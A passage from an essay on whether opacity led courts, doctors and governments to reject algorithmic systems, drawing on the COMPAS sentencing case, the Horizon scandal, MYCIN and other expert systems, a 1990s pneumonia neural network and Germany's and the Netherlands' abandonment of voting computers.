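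Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem gave a more serious reply in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with volunteers and got similar results. But in that experiment, volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. Without that feedback, and for rarer outcomes such as violent crime, people did much worse than the algorithms. In one comparison, people were right about 60 percent of the time and the algorithm nearly 90 percent. When few people reoffend, predicting that nobody will also scores well, so the gap partly reflects people's tendency to expect too much violence.

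This reply supports using formulas instead of intuition, but it gives no reason to keep them secret. In Broward County, at least, a readable version was available that was just as accurate. Publishing the formula would have removed Loomis's complaint about secrecy, though the arguments about race, group data and gender would have continued.

### When the judge was the black box

Courts adopted formulas partly because people had complained that human decisions were opaque. Before the 1970s, an American judge could usually choose any sentence up to the legal maximum without explaining it. Parole boards then decided when to release the prisoner, often without giving reasons either. In *Criminal Sentences* (1973), the federal judge Marvin Frankel called this power lawless. He proposed a commission to write rules for sentencing, and suggested a checklist of factors with numerical weights, perhaps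 with help from a computer.

A study published the following year showed that the lack of rules could hide large differences between judges' sentences. Researchers sent the same 20 case files to 50 federal judges in and around New York. For one man guilty of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine.

The federal parole board began testing guidelines in 1972. It scored each prisoner on items such as previous convictions and employment, then combined this "salient factor score" with the seriousness of the offence to find the usual range of months in prison. The board published the table of ranges, so prisoners could work out their own. In 1976 Congress wrote the guidelines into law and required the board to give written reasons when it departed from them or refused parole.

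Sentencing followed a similar course. Minnesota introduced a published grid in 1980. In 1984 Congress created a federal sentencing commission, whose guidelines took effect in 1987 with a table of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. Judges had to state their reasons in open court. These reforms made sentencing less opaque, but inequality was probably the stronger motive. If the 50 judges had explained themselves fully and still disagreed by 17 years, Congress would have had much the same reason to act. Many judges still found the new federal guidelines rigid and harsh, even though they could read how sentences were set. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory because they let judges increase sentences using facts that no jury had found.

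The judges in *Loomis* pointed out that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". Secret software at least produces the same score from the same inputs, a consistency that the judges Frankel described lacked. But COMPAS again made it impossible to check a result by hand, as anyone could with the parole table of the 1970s.

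### Breath testers and DNA software

Defendants generally have stronger rights to challenge software at trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt, than at sentencing. Some early disputes over those rights involved breath testers, which measure how a driver's breath absorbs infrared light or reacts in a fuel cell. Software then converts the reading into an alcohol level.

In 2005 judges in Seminole County, Florida, threw out hundreds of breath tests because the manufacturer would not disclose how its machine worked. Nobody had shown that the results were wrong. State law entitled drivers to "full information" about their tests, which the judges thought included the software. The restriction did not last. In 2006 the legislature specified that full information did not include manuals, schematics or software.

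New Jersey let experts examine the source code (the instructions that programmers write) for the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine, and its supreme court considered their reviews in *State v. Chun* (2008). The defence's experts criticised the code heavily. The court found one programming error that could distort a result when a driver gave a third breath sample, ordered a correction, and otherwise accepted the machine. Minnesota's supreme court reached a similar result in 2012, also after a dispute over source code. Defendants in both states lost their best argument against the machines once experts had examined the code.

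New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool did less well. The city's medical examiner built it to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. It estimated how many times more likely the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Between 2011 and 2016 the examiner's laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases and refused to give defence lawyers the source code. In 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the code to one defendant's experts. One of them, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes discarded data from its calculation without telling the user. The laboratory maintained that the results were sound. Caproni let the public see the code in 2017, after ProPublica asked for it.

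The laboratory replaced the tool with STRmix, a commercial program, in January 2017, several months before the public learned what Adams had found. Secrecy seems to have served as a cover, since it hid a questionable step for five years, but the public disclosure came too late to prompt the replacement. A Brooklyn judge had already rejected the tool's results in 2015 under the *Frye* test, because scientists did not generally accept them. STRmix is no more readable than the old tool and uses more complex mathematics, though its makers let defence experts inspect the code if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

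Courts still disagree about whether defendants need to see a program's code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court ordered the makers of TrueAllele, another DNA program, to let the defence examine its code. A year later, New York's highest court allowed TrueAllele evidence without disclosure, relying on validation studies and scientists' acceptance of the method. Both cases involved the same program, so its opacity alone cannot explain the different results.

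### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The worst known failure of this kind involved Horizon, the accounting software that the UK Post Office used in its branches from 1999 and that the technology company Fujitsu maintained. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a reported total of more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

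English law made these convictions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output, until the section was repealed under a 1999 Act. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, described this history in a February 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). After the repeal, which the Law Commission had recommended, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

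A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but a subpostmaster saw only the final balance on a screen. Fujitsu, the Post Office's supplier, held the records of known errors, so a court could ask her for evidence of a fault that only Fujitsu could find. In 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal later began to overturn convictions in groups, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining eligible convictions by statute.

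Horizon is a clear case of opacity hiding a system's errors. If subpostmasters had been able to see the error records, their lawyers would have challenged the evidence years earlier. The convictions were overturned because the system had made mistakes, not because the accused could not examine it. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025.

The old section 69 might not have prevented this, because a duty to prove reliability helps only if the other side can test the proof. Fujitsu employees gave evidence in some trials that Horizon was reliable, and they could presumably have signed certificates to the same effect.

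Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. By March she had proposed a more flexible version that would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that the minister seemed determined to use procedural rules instead of legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. He also read from a letter in which the minister acknowledged that France, Germany and India all require some proof that digital evidence is reliable or authentic, and he said that their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt".

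Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the plan a "quick fix" in the same debate. She asked how someone facing a computer error could make a case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged", as Parallel Parliament records. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. That concern is understandable, since phone records, card payments and camera footage all come from computers. But Chakrabarti's second amendment would have required proof only where someone had a reasonable basis for a challenge. By 1 May the bill had become law without that amendment, and the presumption was still in place.

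### A proposed American rule for evidence from AI

American federal courts have no general presumption of this kind. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable, but a party might avoid the check by presenting a program's output through someone who only ran the program. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself. Its drafters were initially thinking partly of older technology, since an early note from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules mentioned software for measuring blood alcohol and interpreting DNA.

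The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters thought it premature. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or good validation tests could be enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded with a compromise. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the AI had reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

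Under the draft note to judges, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. This makes opacity a reason to exclude evidence even when nobody has found an error. But the party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system learned and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. A neural network with an excellent record could meet that standard even if no one could say why it had matched a particular face, while COMPAS might struggle to meet it because its test results are mixed.

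At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts before sending the revised rule forward, and the committee above it agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, an advocacy group for corporate defendants, mentions a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Even if the rule took effect, it would not help a defendant in Loomis's position, because the federal rules of evidence, like Wisconsin's, generally do not apply at sentencing.

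## Were early expert systems and medical neural networks dropped because nobody could follow them?

Most early expert systems could show users how they had reached their advice, so opacity cannot be the main reason they fell out of use. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and applies it to new cases. Many people who built these systems in the 1970s and 1980s regarded explanation as essential. If being easy to follow were enough to get a technology adopted, their programs should have spread widely. The opposite case is a neural network from the 1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia accurately, although nobody could follow how it reached its predictions.

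### How MYCIN explained its advice

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives one of its rules in English. If a laboratory dye test shows that an organism is gram-negative, and the organism is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria, a group of bacteria that includes a cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely hold.

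The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it checked the conditions of the rules that could supply an identity. When it lacked a fact, it tried other rules that could supply it or displayed a question for the doctor. It stored every goal in a branching record called the history tree, along with the rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded.

The explanations came from that record. In one consultation, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program displayed the rule that would use the answer. The organism was already known to be a gram-negative rod that could grow with or without oxygen, so if the patient had not caught it in hospital, it probably belonged to a family that includes many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moved one level up the tree and showed that the program needed the family to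 identify the organism.

The HOW command moved down the tree instead. When the doctor typed HOW about the organism's use of oxygen, the program gave the number of the rule that had supplied this fact. For the dye test, it gave the reply "You said so" and the number of the question. The program could translate any rule into an English sentence because its builders had composed every rule from 60 standard parts, each with its own English template.

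These explanations were more faithful than the reasons a lender extracts from a second, simpler model, because the rules on the screen had actually produced the advice. But they did not explain why a rule was true. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter in the builders' 1984 book about the project, acknowledges that MYCIN's rules did not distinguish between very different kinds of connection. A rule might record a coincidence, such as more left-handed patients at one hospital having caught a certain infection, or a cause, such as a drug that can make people deaf. William Clancey, who worked on the program, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that only a deeper model of the disease could justify such links. A doctor could therefore read a rule and still find it as nonintuitive as some applicants find a credit scorecard.

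### Ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN's advice was good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test on ten difficult past cases of meningitis from a county hospital, chosen by a physician who did not know the program's methods. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, ranging from specialists in infectious disease to a medical student, prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

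| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases where most raters approved | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident (trainee doctor) | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
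| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With ten patients, that is good evidence that it was about as good as the specialists, but weak evidence that it was better. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The county hospital's doctors didn't miss a treatable infection either, but they often prescribed more drugs than necessary. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

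MYCIN could therefore match experts and display its reasoning, but it never entered routine clinical use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter in the builders' book, explains why. Most doctors seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of which were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour on the busy research computer that ran the program.

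MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in 1978, partly for reasons that had nothing to do with doctors. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, funding was hard to get, and the builders had become more interested in fixing the program's scientific shortcomings elsewhere. New antibiotics soon made its knowledge out of date. The builders had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. They expected doctors to reject MYCIN but never offered it to them, so strictly speaking, doctors did not reject it.

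The group's next program, ONCOCIN, was designed to avoid these problems. It advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy, and they began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. It replaced a paper form they already had to fill in, needed only five to seven minutes per patient, and took half an hour to learn. One clinic at the builders' own university is a favourable setting, but doctors treating patients did use ONCOCIN, and its main changes from the earlier program were in speed and convenience.

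### What doctors asked for

MYCIN's builders had believed that doctors rejected purely statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice. Teach and Shortliffe, who had been one of MYCIN's main developers, surveyed 146 doctors to find out what they wanted (*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, 1981). The doctors rated 15 possible requirements for a program that gives medical advice, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

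A program's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and being available at any time and place ranked second, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment scored −0.25 and never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, both near the bottom of the list. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

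The answers don't fully support that conclusion. The low-scoring items were demands for perfection, which doctors don't expect from human consultants either. The doctors were never asked to choose between a program that gave explanations and a more accurate one that didn't. The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had signed up for a course on AI in medicine, and the other 61 came from a group of 149 doctors connected with Stanford, most of whom didn't reply.

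MYCIN is a useful test of these stated preferences because it met the doctors' first demand but not their second. Doctors may want explanations from a program they already use, but explanations may not be enough to make them start using one. American law now gives some weight to the same preference by exempting certain advisory software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice.

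### The "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie, who helped build INTERNIST-1, a much broader program for diagnosing adult diseases, explained the lack of acceptance differently. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they partly blamed early developers, including themselves, for choosing an overambitious role for the computer, in which the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for the program's verdict.

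*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how a doctor using INTERNIST-1 translated the patient's symptoms and test results into a vocabulary of 5,000 terms, typed them in, and watched the program slowly work through the case. This usually took 60 to 90 minutes. The developers came to realise that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, so few need a machine to take over the diagnosis completely.

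INTERNIST-1's knowledge was fairly readable. The program listed the findings for each disease and gave each finding two scores, one from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease and one from 1 to 5 for how often it occurred in people with the disease. For alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice scored 1 and 3, because jaundice has many other causes and about half of these patients have it.

The developers kept this knowledge and changed what doctors could do with it. The new program, Quick Medical Reference, ran on a personal computer and answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red blood cell count, and get a ranked list of 135 possibilities with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. She could also enter a diagnosis she suspected and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which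 expected findings were absent, and what to check next.

This criticism overlaps with a complaint about opacity, since a doctor who receives only a verdict has little to check. But even if such a program had printed all its reasoning, it would still have taken an hour and left the doctor with little part in the diagnosis. Simpler tools did better. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic program was widely used but pointed out that diagnostic systems in general, most of them simple, had become common.

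### What happened to the commercial systems

Companies also built expert systems in the 1980s to approve loans, diagnose faults and plan production. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up by telephone on an important subset of the commercial applications in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 most of these had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were thriving.

Gill found that the systems had generally failed for managerial reasons rather than because of technical performance or cost. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company struggled to move it from development to routine maintenance, or priorities changed. "Lack of acceptance" could include some users who disliked advice whose reasoning they could not follow, but Gill did not identify opacity as a leading cause. The sample probably overstates how well expert systems survived, because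 *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes it as a set of early successes. Even so, we cannot tell whether a five-year survival rate of one third is low without a figure for ordinary business software of the same period.

Nurminen and colleagues followed eight systems they had helped build at Nokia, which provide concrete examples of Gill's categories. Nokia stopped using a program for configuring telephone exchanges when its fixed-line business shrank. A program for designing cables produced too few kinds of design, and engineers had no easy way to correct its suggestions. Users of a project planner preferred to move tasks by hand, though the program could schedule them automatically.

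One of the eight, a program for designing radio circuits, did suffer from something like opacity. Its layer of rules hid the details of several awkward engineering tools. The program worked in trials, but hiding so much confused the engineers. The company stopped trying to automate the design, partly because the design rules were hard to keep up to date. It kept the program's graphical interface, which let engineers work directly on the circuit diagram.

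### How readable rules became hard to follow

XCON, the best-known commercial expert system, did become opaque to the people who maintained it. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, used it to turn a customer's order into a complete configuration of cabinets, drives and cables. A typical computer had about 90 components, and many rules governed how they could fit together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week.

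Suppose one rule puts each disk drive in the lowest empty slot, and another adds a second cabinet when the first is full. An engineer then adds a rule that reserves the lowest slot for a new kind of tape drive. All three rules are easy to read, but an order that used to fit in one cabinet may now need two. That may make a cable too short, which may trigger a fourth rule written years ago for a different purpose. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs might interact like this, not counting longer chains.

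XCON was therefore opaque because it was complex as a whole, although no single part was complex. The opacity was only partial, since an engineer could still list the rules that had fired for one order and follow them in sequence. But she could not reliably predict how a change would affect all the other orders, which was what a maintainer most needed to know.

Although XCON was hard to follow, it still performed satisfactorily, and Digital did not abandon it. Soloway and colleagues describe how the company developed a new programming language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it so that engineers could maintain it more easily. Like SCHUFA, Digital replaced something hard to follow with a better-organised version that did the same job. But Digital acted because opacity made the program expensive to change. Customers had no reason to care how XCON chose their cables as long as they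 received the right ones.

Rules that were public from the start could also become hard to follow. A Finnish bank used one of the Nokia systems to assess farm loans. Most of its knowledge came from existing documents about loan policies and regulations, but encoding them took a few thousand rules, which Nurminen and colleagues found difficult to check and maintain. Publishing every rule of a large system would therefore end its secrecy, but its own staff might still be unable to predict what it will do.

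### The pneumonia network

In the mid-1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors send low-risk patients home, since hospital care is expensive, and admit the rest. Rich Caruana, then a doctoral student, trained a neural network for the project. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained why nobody had used it on patients.

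The network was the most accurate model. It scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a fixed weight. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

Another team on the project, which included Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, used a program that learned if-then rules from the same kind of records. Their model was less accurate than the network, but people could read it. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this was dangerously wrong as a guide to treatment, because asthma makes pneumonia more serious.

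The rule did describe the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care because they were in danger, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but only 60 die with intensive care. If 110 of every 1,000 other patients die, a model trained on these outcomes will predict that patients with asthma have little more than half the risk of the others. A doctor who followed the model would then send home patients who needed intensive care.

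The network had learned from similar records, so it had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that no readable model had revealed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

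Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem. The researchers tested their models on patient records they had set aside, but hospitals had given the asthma patients in that group intensive care too, so a model that predicted few deaths among them would have been right. The error would have appeared only after the model changed who received treatment. A trial that followed the network's advice could have exposed it, but might have killed some of the patients. This is an important exception to Kroll's argument for measuring inputs, outputs and results, because doctors were already protecting these patients when the available results were recorded.

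### Was the network really much better?

The researchers may have given up less accuracy than the story suggests. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, published in 1997 by Gregory Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana and Buchanan, compared eight methods. They built the models from 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other for the decision that mattered, which was picking out patients who would survive. Of the roughly 30 percent of patients the models selected as safest, fewer than 1.5 percent died.

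Cooper and colleagues thought the difference in the number of variables mattered more than the difference in the models' errors, because a short model could become a paper guideline. This was a practical reason to prefer readable models in hospitals where doctors did not carry computers. In the same year, Michael Fine, another member of the project, and colleagues published a point system derived from 14,199 patients in the same hospital database. Doctors still use it, and they can add up the points by hand.

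Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It gives each factor, such as age or blood pressure, its own curve showing how risk changes with that factor. The model adds up the values from the curves, plus some adjustments for pairs of factors that matter together, and converts the total into a probability of death. Unlike a scorecard, a curve can take any shape that fits the data, but a doctor can still look at it and ask whether it makes sense.

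On the pneumonia records, with 46 factors, this model scored 0.858, about the same as the old network. Random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.846. Logistic regression scored 0.843, far better than the 0.77 in the story from the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from different versions of the data or different preparation of the variables. If the later figure is fairer, the network's advantage over logistic regression was less than 0.02 rather than 0.09.

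The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and it showed the same suspicious pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. This time experts could see the errors and correct them by removing or redrawing the relevant part of the model. But a readable model lets experts catch only the errors that look odd to them. If the records had overstated the danger of an illness that doctors already fear, the error would have looked reasonable and might well have stayed in.

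### Opacity or fear of error?

Opacity was the reason for rejecting the pneumonia network, by the definition that distinguished the two histories of the parking permit program. Nobody had found a fault by examining the network, and fixing the suspected asthma fault would not have been enough to get it accepted. If the researchers had been able to see how the network worked, they could have looked for other dangerous patterns and corrected them, and they probably would have used it.

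But the researchers minded opacity because it might conceal errors. No patient had demanded a reason, and no law required one, as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does for a refused loan. If the researchers had had a safe way to find the network's mistakes without reading it, they probably would not have objected. Because the network was opaque, they had no good way to settle whether their fear was justified. Refusing it was easier because a readable model was nearly as accurate. If the network had had a nine-point advantage, refusing it would have been much harder to defend with lives at stake.

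The evidence for this comes mainly from people who took part in the project, writing about twenty years later. Quiet decisions not to use a technology, like this one, usually leave no record.

Another neural network from the same decade, PAPNET, did reach the market. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1995 to find suspicious cells on cervical smears that laboratory staff had already passed as normal. Its maker went bankrupt in 1999, after critics questioned whether the extra abnormalities it found were worth the cost. PAPNET's network was no easier to understand than the pneumonia network, but the system displayed the suspicious cells on a screen, so a trained person could check whether it was right.

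## Why did Germany give up its voting computers when other countries kept theirs?

In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of voting computers in the September 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional, although nobody had shown that they had miscounted a single vote. Few decisions come closer to ending a technology because it was opaque. About two million Germans had voted on the machines, which kept no record of a vote outside their own memory. Voters therefore had nothing they could check, whereas a laboratory worker who doubted PAPNET could look at the cells it had picked out.

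### What a voter could see

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009) described how the machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap, worked. A voter pressed a button on a keypad covered with a copy of the ballot paper and read her choice on a small display. A counter on the officials' table then went up by one. The machine stored her vote on a removable memory module, and when the polls closed it added up the votes and printed the totals.

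An observer could check only that the machine had counted as many votes as there were voters. Suppose 500 people vote in a school hall, and faulty software moves 20 votes from party A to party B. The counter shows 500, the list of voters has 500 names ticked, and the printed totals add up to 500. Each of the 20 voters saw party A on the display. Officials could print every stored vote as a ballot paper and count the papers by hand, but the papers would contain the same 20 errors.

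The software was on two chips under a screwed-down cover with the manufacturer's seals. Officials could check that it was the approved version by comparing two checksums (short codes calculated from the program) with those in the manufacturer's documents. But the program calculated its own checksums, so a doctored version could display the right ones. A federal institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to publish the reports because they contained Nedap's trade secrets. The machines therefore combined secrecy with lay opacity.

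### The judgment of 3 March 2009

Two voters, the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist, challenged the election, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*. They argued that the machines were unconstitutional and could be hacked. NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* reports that the court upheld the first argument.

The judges started from the principle that elections must be public. No article of the German constitution states this explicitly, so they derived it from the provisions on democracy, the republic and the rule of law. They reasoned that voters hand power to parliament through an election and can trust the result only if they can check how it came about. In a republic, citizens as well as officials must be able to do this checking. All essential steps of an election must therefore be open to public examination unless another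 constitutional interest justifies an exception.

For voting computers, this means that citizens must be able to check the casting and counting of votes "reliably and without special expert knowledge". A voter must be able to see for herself that the machine has recorded her vote correctly, at least in a form that officials could use for a recount. Neither a message on a display nor a printout of the totals is enough, so a machine may not store votes only in electronic memory.

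The government relied on official testing, seals, secure storage and criminal penalties for fraud. The judges held that all of these together could not make up for citizens' inability to check the election themselves. Publishing the test reports and source code would not have been enough either, they said, because only specialists could evaluate them and the tests took place long before anyone voted. The court thus rejected the machines' opacity to ordinary voters, not just their secrecy. Most courts and legislatures have tolerated such opacity in other technologies.

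The judges also considered whether anything could justify an exception. They accepted postal voting, which is also hard to observe, because it lets more people take part. Voting computers prevent some spoiled ballots and counting mistakes, but so would a machine that keeps a separate record of each vote. Ballot secrecy does not prevent a voter from checking her own vote. Speed did not justify an exception either, because Germany usually has a preliminary result within hours of a paper election.

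The court upheld the statute that allowed voting machines. The statute permitted them "in place of voting slips and ballot boxes", which the court read as allowing machines that also keep a record voters can check. But it held the interior ministry's ordinance, which set the detailed requirements, unconstitutional because it did not require such a record. The judges could not interpret the ordinance as requiring one, partly because there were several ways to meet such a requirement and nothing in the ordinance indicated which to choose.

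The court let the 2005 election result stand. It found no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, so any effect on the make-up of parliament was marginal at most. The court decided that so small a possible effect did not justify the disruption of unseating elected members, and noted that the authorities had not broken the constitution deliberately.

### Was opacity really the ground?

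The judges also considered the risk of error, writing that software faults are hard to notice and can affect every machine at once. Someone who wants to falsify a paper election, by contrast, has to tamper with many ballots and will probably get caught. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the judges that a person with brief training could swap a memory chip in a closely related Dutch model in under five minutes. As with the pneumonia network, part of the objection to opacity was that it might hide errors.

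But the court left open whether the machines met the technical standards, and its reasoning would apply even to a machine that nobody could hack. It also said that a machine would pass if it printed each vote on paper for the voter to check before the paper went into a box, or if it scanned and counted ballots that voters had marked by hand. A Nedap computer with the same software and such a printer would have had the same faults, but the judges would have accepted it, so the legal objection was to opacity.

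It explains less about what happened next. Bundeswahlleiterin's *Voting machines*, a page from Germany's federal returning officer, confirms that the judgment did not ban voting computers in principle. Even so, Germans have marked paper ballots in every federal election since, most recently in February 2025. The court restricted voting computers, but the authorities in effect abandoned them, probably because they saw too little benefit in a machine that also needed paper. Germany had already tried mechanical voting machines in the 1960s, and they failed to catch on because they were expensive and saved little time.

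### The Netherlands: radio signals instead of opacity

The Dutch gave up almost the same machine before the German ruling, for a different reason. Their government had promoted voting computers since 1994, and *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer* (Gonggrijp and Hengeveld) reports that one Nedap model served 90 percent of Dutch voters. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) points out that the rules required a provably tiny failure rate in storing votes but did not mention recounts. Only one institute saw the source code, and its reports were secret.

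In 2006 Rop Gonggrijp, a well-known hacker, helped found a group called "We don't trust voting computers". The group got hold of some Nedap machines and figured out how their software worked. Seven weeks before a general election, it showed on national television that someone could replace the chips and make a machine miscount undetected. The group also made one of the machines play chess to prove that it was an ordinary computer.

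The activists had also discovered that the display gave off faint radio signals. One large party had an accented letter in its name, which changed the signal, so someone with an antenna could tell who was voting for it. The intelligence service then found that another make of machine, used in Amsterdam, was much worse, because its screen could be read from up to 40 metres away. The minister suspended that make three weeks before the election. In October 2007 an Amsterdam court withdrew approval of the Nedap machines too, according to NDI's *Netherlands*.

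The activists cared most about whether anyone could verify the count. But Dutch law required a secret ballot and had no rule about verification, so Pieters, in *Combatting electoral traces*, argues that both the activists and the government found it convenient to concentrate on the radio signals. A participant interviewed by Duenas-Cid (2024), in *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies*, thought the activists would have lost in court without the argument about the signals. The legal ground was therefore insecurity, specifically the risk to ballot secrecy.

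The Dutch rejected even a voting machine whose output voters could read, so opacity was not what kept voting computers out. An official commission had rejected any system without paper, for the sake of transparency, and recommended a machine that would only print the voter's choice for her to check and put in a ballot box. Such a machine would probably have satisfied the German judges. But a prototype with enough shielding to block the radio signals weighed almost 100 kilograms, and testing thousands of them seemed impractical. According to IT World Canada, the interior ministry also objected that new equipment would cost a lot and offer "insufficient added value" over paper and pencil. The government returned to paper in May 2008.

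Most Dutch voters still trusted the machines. Surveys cited by Duenas-Cid found that the share with a high level of trust in them fell from 84 percent in 2006 to 69 percent in 2010. In 2010, 47 percent still preferred voting by machine and 24 percent preferred paper. This trust may have been partly justified. *User Research of a Voting Machine* reports a test with 566 voters on election day, in which the Nedap machine's output matched every vote entered. But such a test would not reveal software designed to cheat only in real elections.

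The Netherlands has not reversed its decision since. In May 2025 the interior minister told the senate that voting computers had no place in Dutch elections, as recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg* (2025). She cited cyberattacks and a 2017 estimate that introducing ballot printers and counting machines would cost €260 million to €365 million. She added that even the appearance of interference could cast doubt on a result.

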